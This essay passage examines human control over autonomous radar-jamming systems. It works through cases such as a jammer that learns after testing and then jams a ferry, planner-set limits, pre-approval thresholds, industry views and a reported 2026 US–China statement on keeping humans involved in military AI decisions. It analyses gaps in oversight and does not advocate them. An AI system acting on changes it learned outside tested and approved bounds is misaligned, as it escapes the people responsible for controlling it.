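The best case for real control comes when an officer learns that radar A guides missiles and makes it the priority, and the system shifts its jamming from both radars to A alone. The jamming changed because the officer's reasons changed, and without the new order the system would have kept splitting its power. But the officer may not know that this leaves radar B free to work. In that case, the officer has real control over A but little more than nominal control over B. If the display shows that B is about to go unjammed and the officer confirms the order anyway, the officer controls both results.

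The unfamiliar radar that serves both enemy fighters and airliners is a much harder case. The system cannot tell that airliners depend on the radar, so it cannot respond to the most important reason not to jam it. The officer's supervision adds little if the display shows only a hostile radar. Planners could have accounted for the airliners by forbidding jamming near the airport. The control would then have been real, though the officer would have had no part in it. If the planners knew that such radars operated in the region and sent the jammer anyway, the mistake traces back to their decision, much as the drunk driver's crash traces back to the decision to drink. If nobody could reasonably have known about the radar, the mistake may be an accident.

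The argument for real control is weakest when the system acts on something it learned after testing. Suppose a jammer passes its tests, learns over three flights to treat a certain pattern of signals as a threat, and on the fourth flight jams a ferry whose radar fits the pattern. The testers understood the version they tested. The designers understand how the system learns but may never hear about the flight. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission, perhaps believing that the tests still apply. This is almost exactly the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which several people each have only part of the understanding.

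Someone could close the gap by approving the learning itself. That person would need to know how far tested copies of the system had diverged, decide whether the jammer may keep what it learns between flights, and accept responsibility for the consequences. They still couldn't predict the result, but they would have a better idea of the possible outcomes. Such approval is probably reasonable over open sea. Near shipping lanes, the approver would struggle to justify a fourth flight if the unit had not first deleted the learned changes or had testers check them.

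In the last case, an airport reports interference, the report takes three minutes to reach the aircraft, and the officer stops the jamming within two seconds. The officer is not to blame for the three-minute delay. The order ended the interference, but no person had made the choice to start it. If planners had limited jamming of unlisted emitters to ten seconds, they would have controlled the harm without any order. The officer's responsibility begins when the report arrives. If the officer had then waited another minute because stopping would have exposed the strike aircraft, that extra minute would have been the officer's own decision, and it might have been the right one.

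### Signing off before the mission

In 2018, Aviation Today interviewed Chris Rappa of BAE Systems and John Thompson of Northrop Grumman, who seem to want opposite things. Rappa would take people out of the decision cycle. Thompson, who called himself "a big fan of people", expects them always to sign off, either in real time or in advance.

Rappa's and Thompson's positions may be close in practice. A commander who approves in advance any radar above a set probability is out of the fast cycle, as Rappa wants, but a human signature remains on the decision, as Thompson expects. They differ over how much that signature matters. By the standard of tracing, it counts only if the commander knows what the probability means in the area where the aircraft will fly and expects to answer for the mistakes that the threshold permits. Otherwise the commander is like a person who presses a button whenever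 a light comes on, except that the commander gives approval in advance.

Dan Kilfoyle of Raytheon took a position between them. He expected that pilots would always be able to deal with some threats themselves, but that their role would shrink as the time between detection and attack became shorter. He also thought pilots would have to learn to trust the system. Well-placed distrust is just as useful for control, because a pilot who always trusts the system will not intervene in the few cases where it is wrong.

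After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

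The broader wording covers jamming, since choosing to attack a radar is a military decision. Its effect depends on what "involved" means. If a person has to approve each decision, the rule forbids any autonomous jamming mode. It would also forbid missile defences that fire without approval of each shot. Horowitz and Scharre list both the United States and China as having such defences, so neither government is likely to have intended such a ban. If a person only has to set the goal and the limits, intent-level supervision already complies, and so does almost anything that a person switches on.

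The narrower wording would probably exclude most jamming, since disrupting one radar for a few seconds is not a major action. Jamming a country's whole air defence network at the start of an attack would be part of a major action, but a person would have ordered the attack.

The harder case is a small action with large consequences. In peacetime, a patrol aircraft's electronic warfare system might detect an unfamiliar radar on a foreign warship, classify it as a missile threat and start jamming. The warship's crew could take that as the first move of an attack. To keep a person involved in such a choice, a commander would have to decide before the patrol whether the system may jam without approval, and the aircraft's crew would have to know the answer. The warship's crew could not tell whether anyone had made that decision, because the jamming signal is the same either way.
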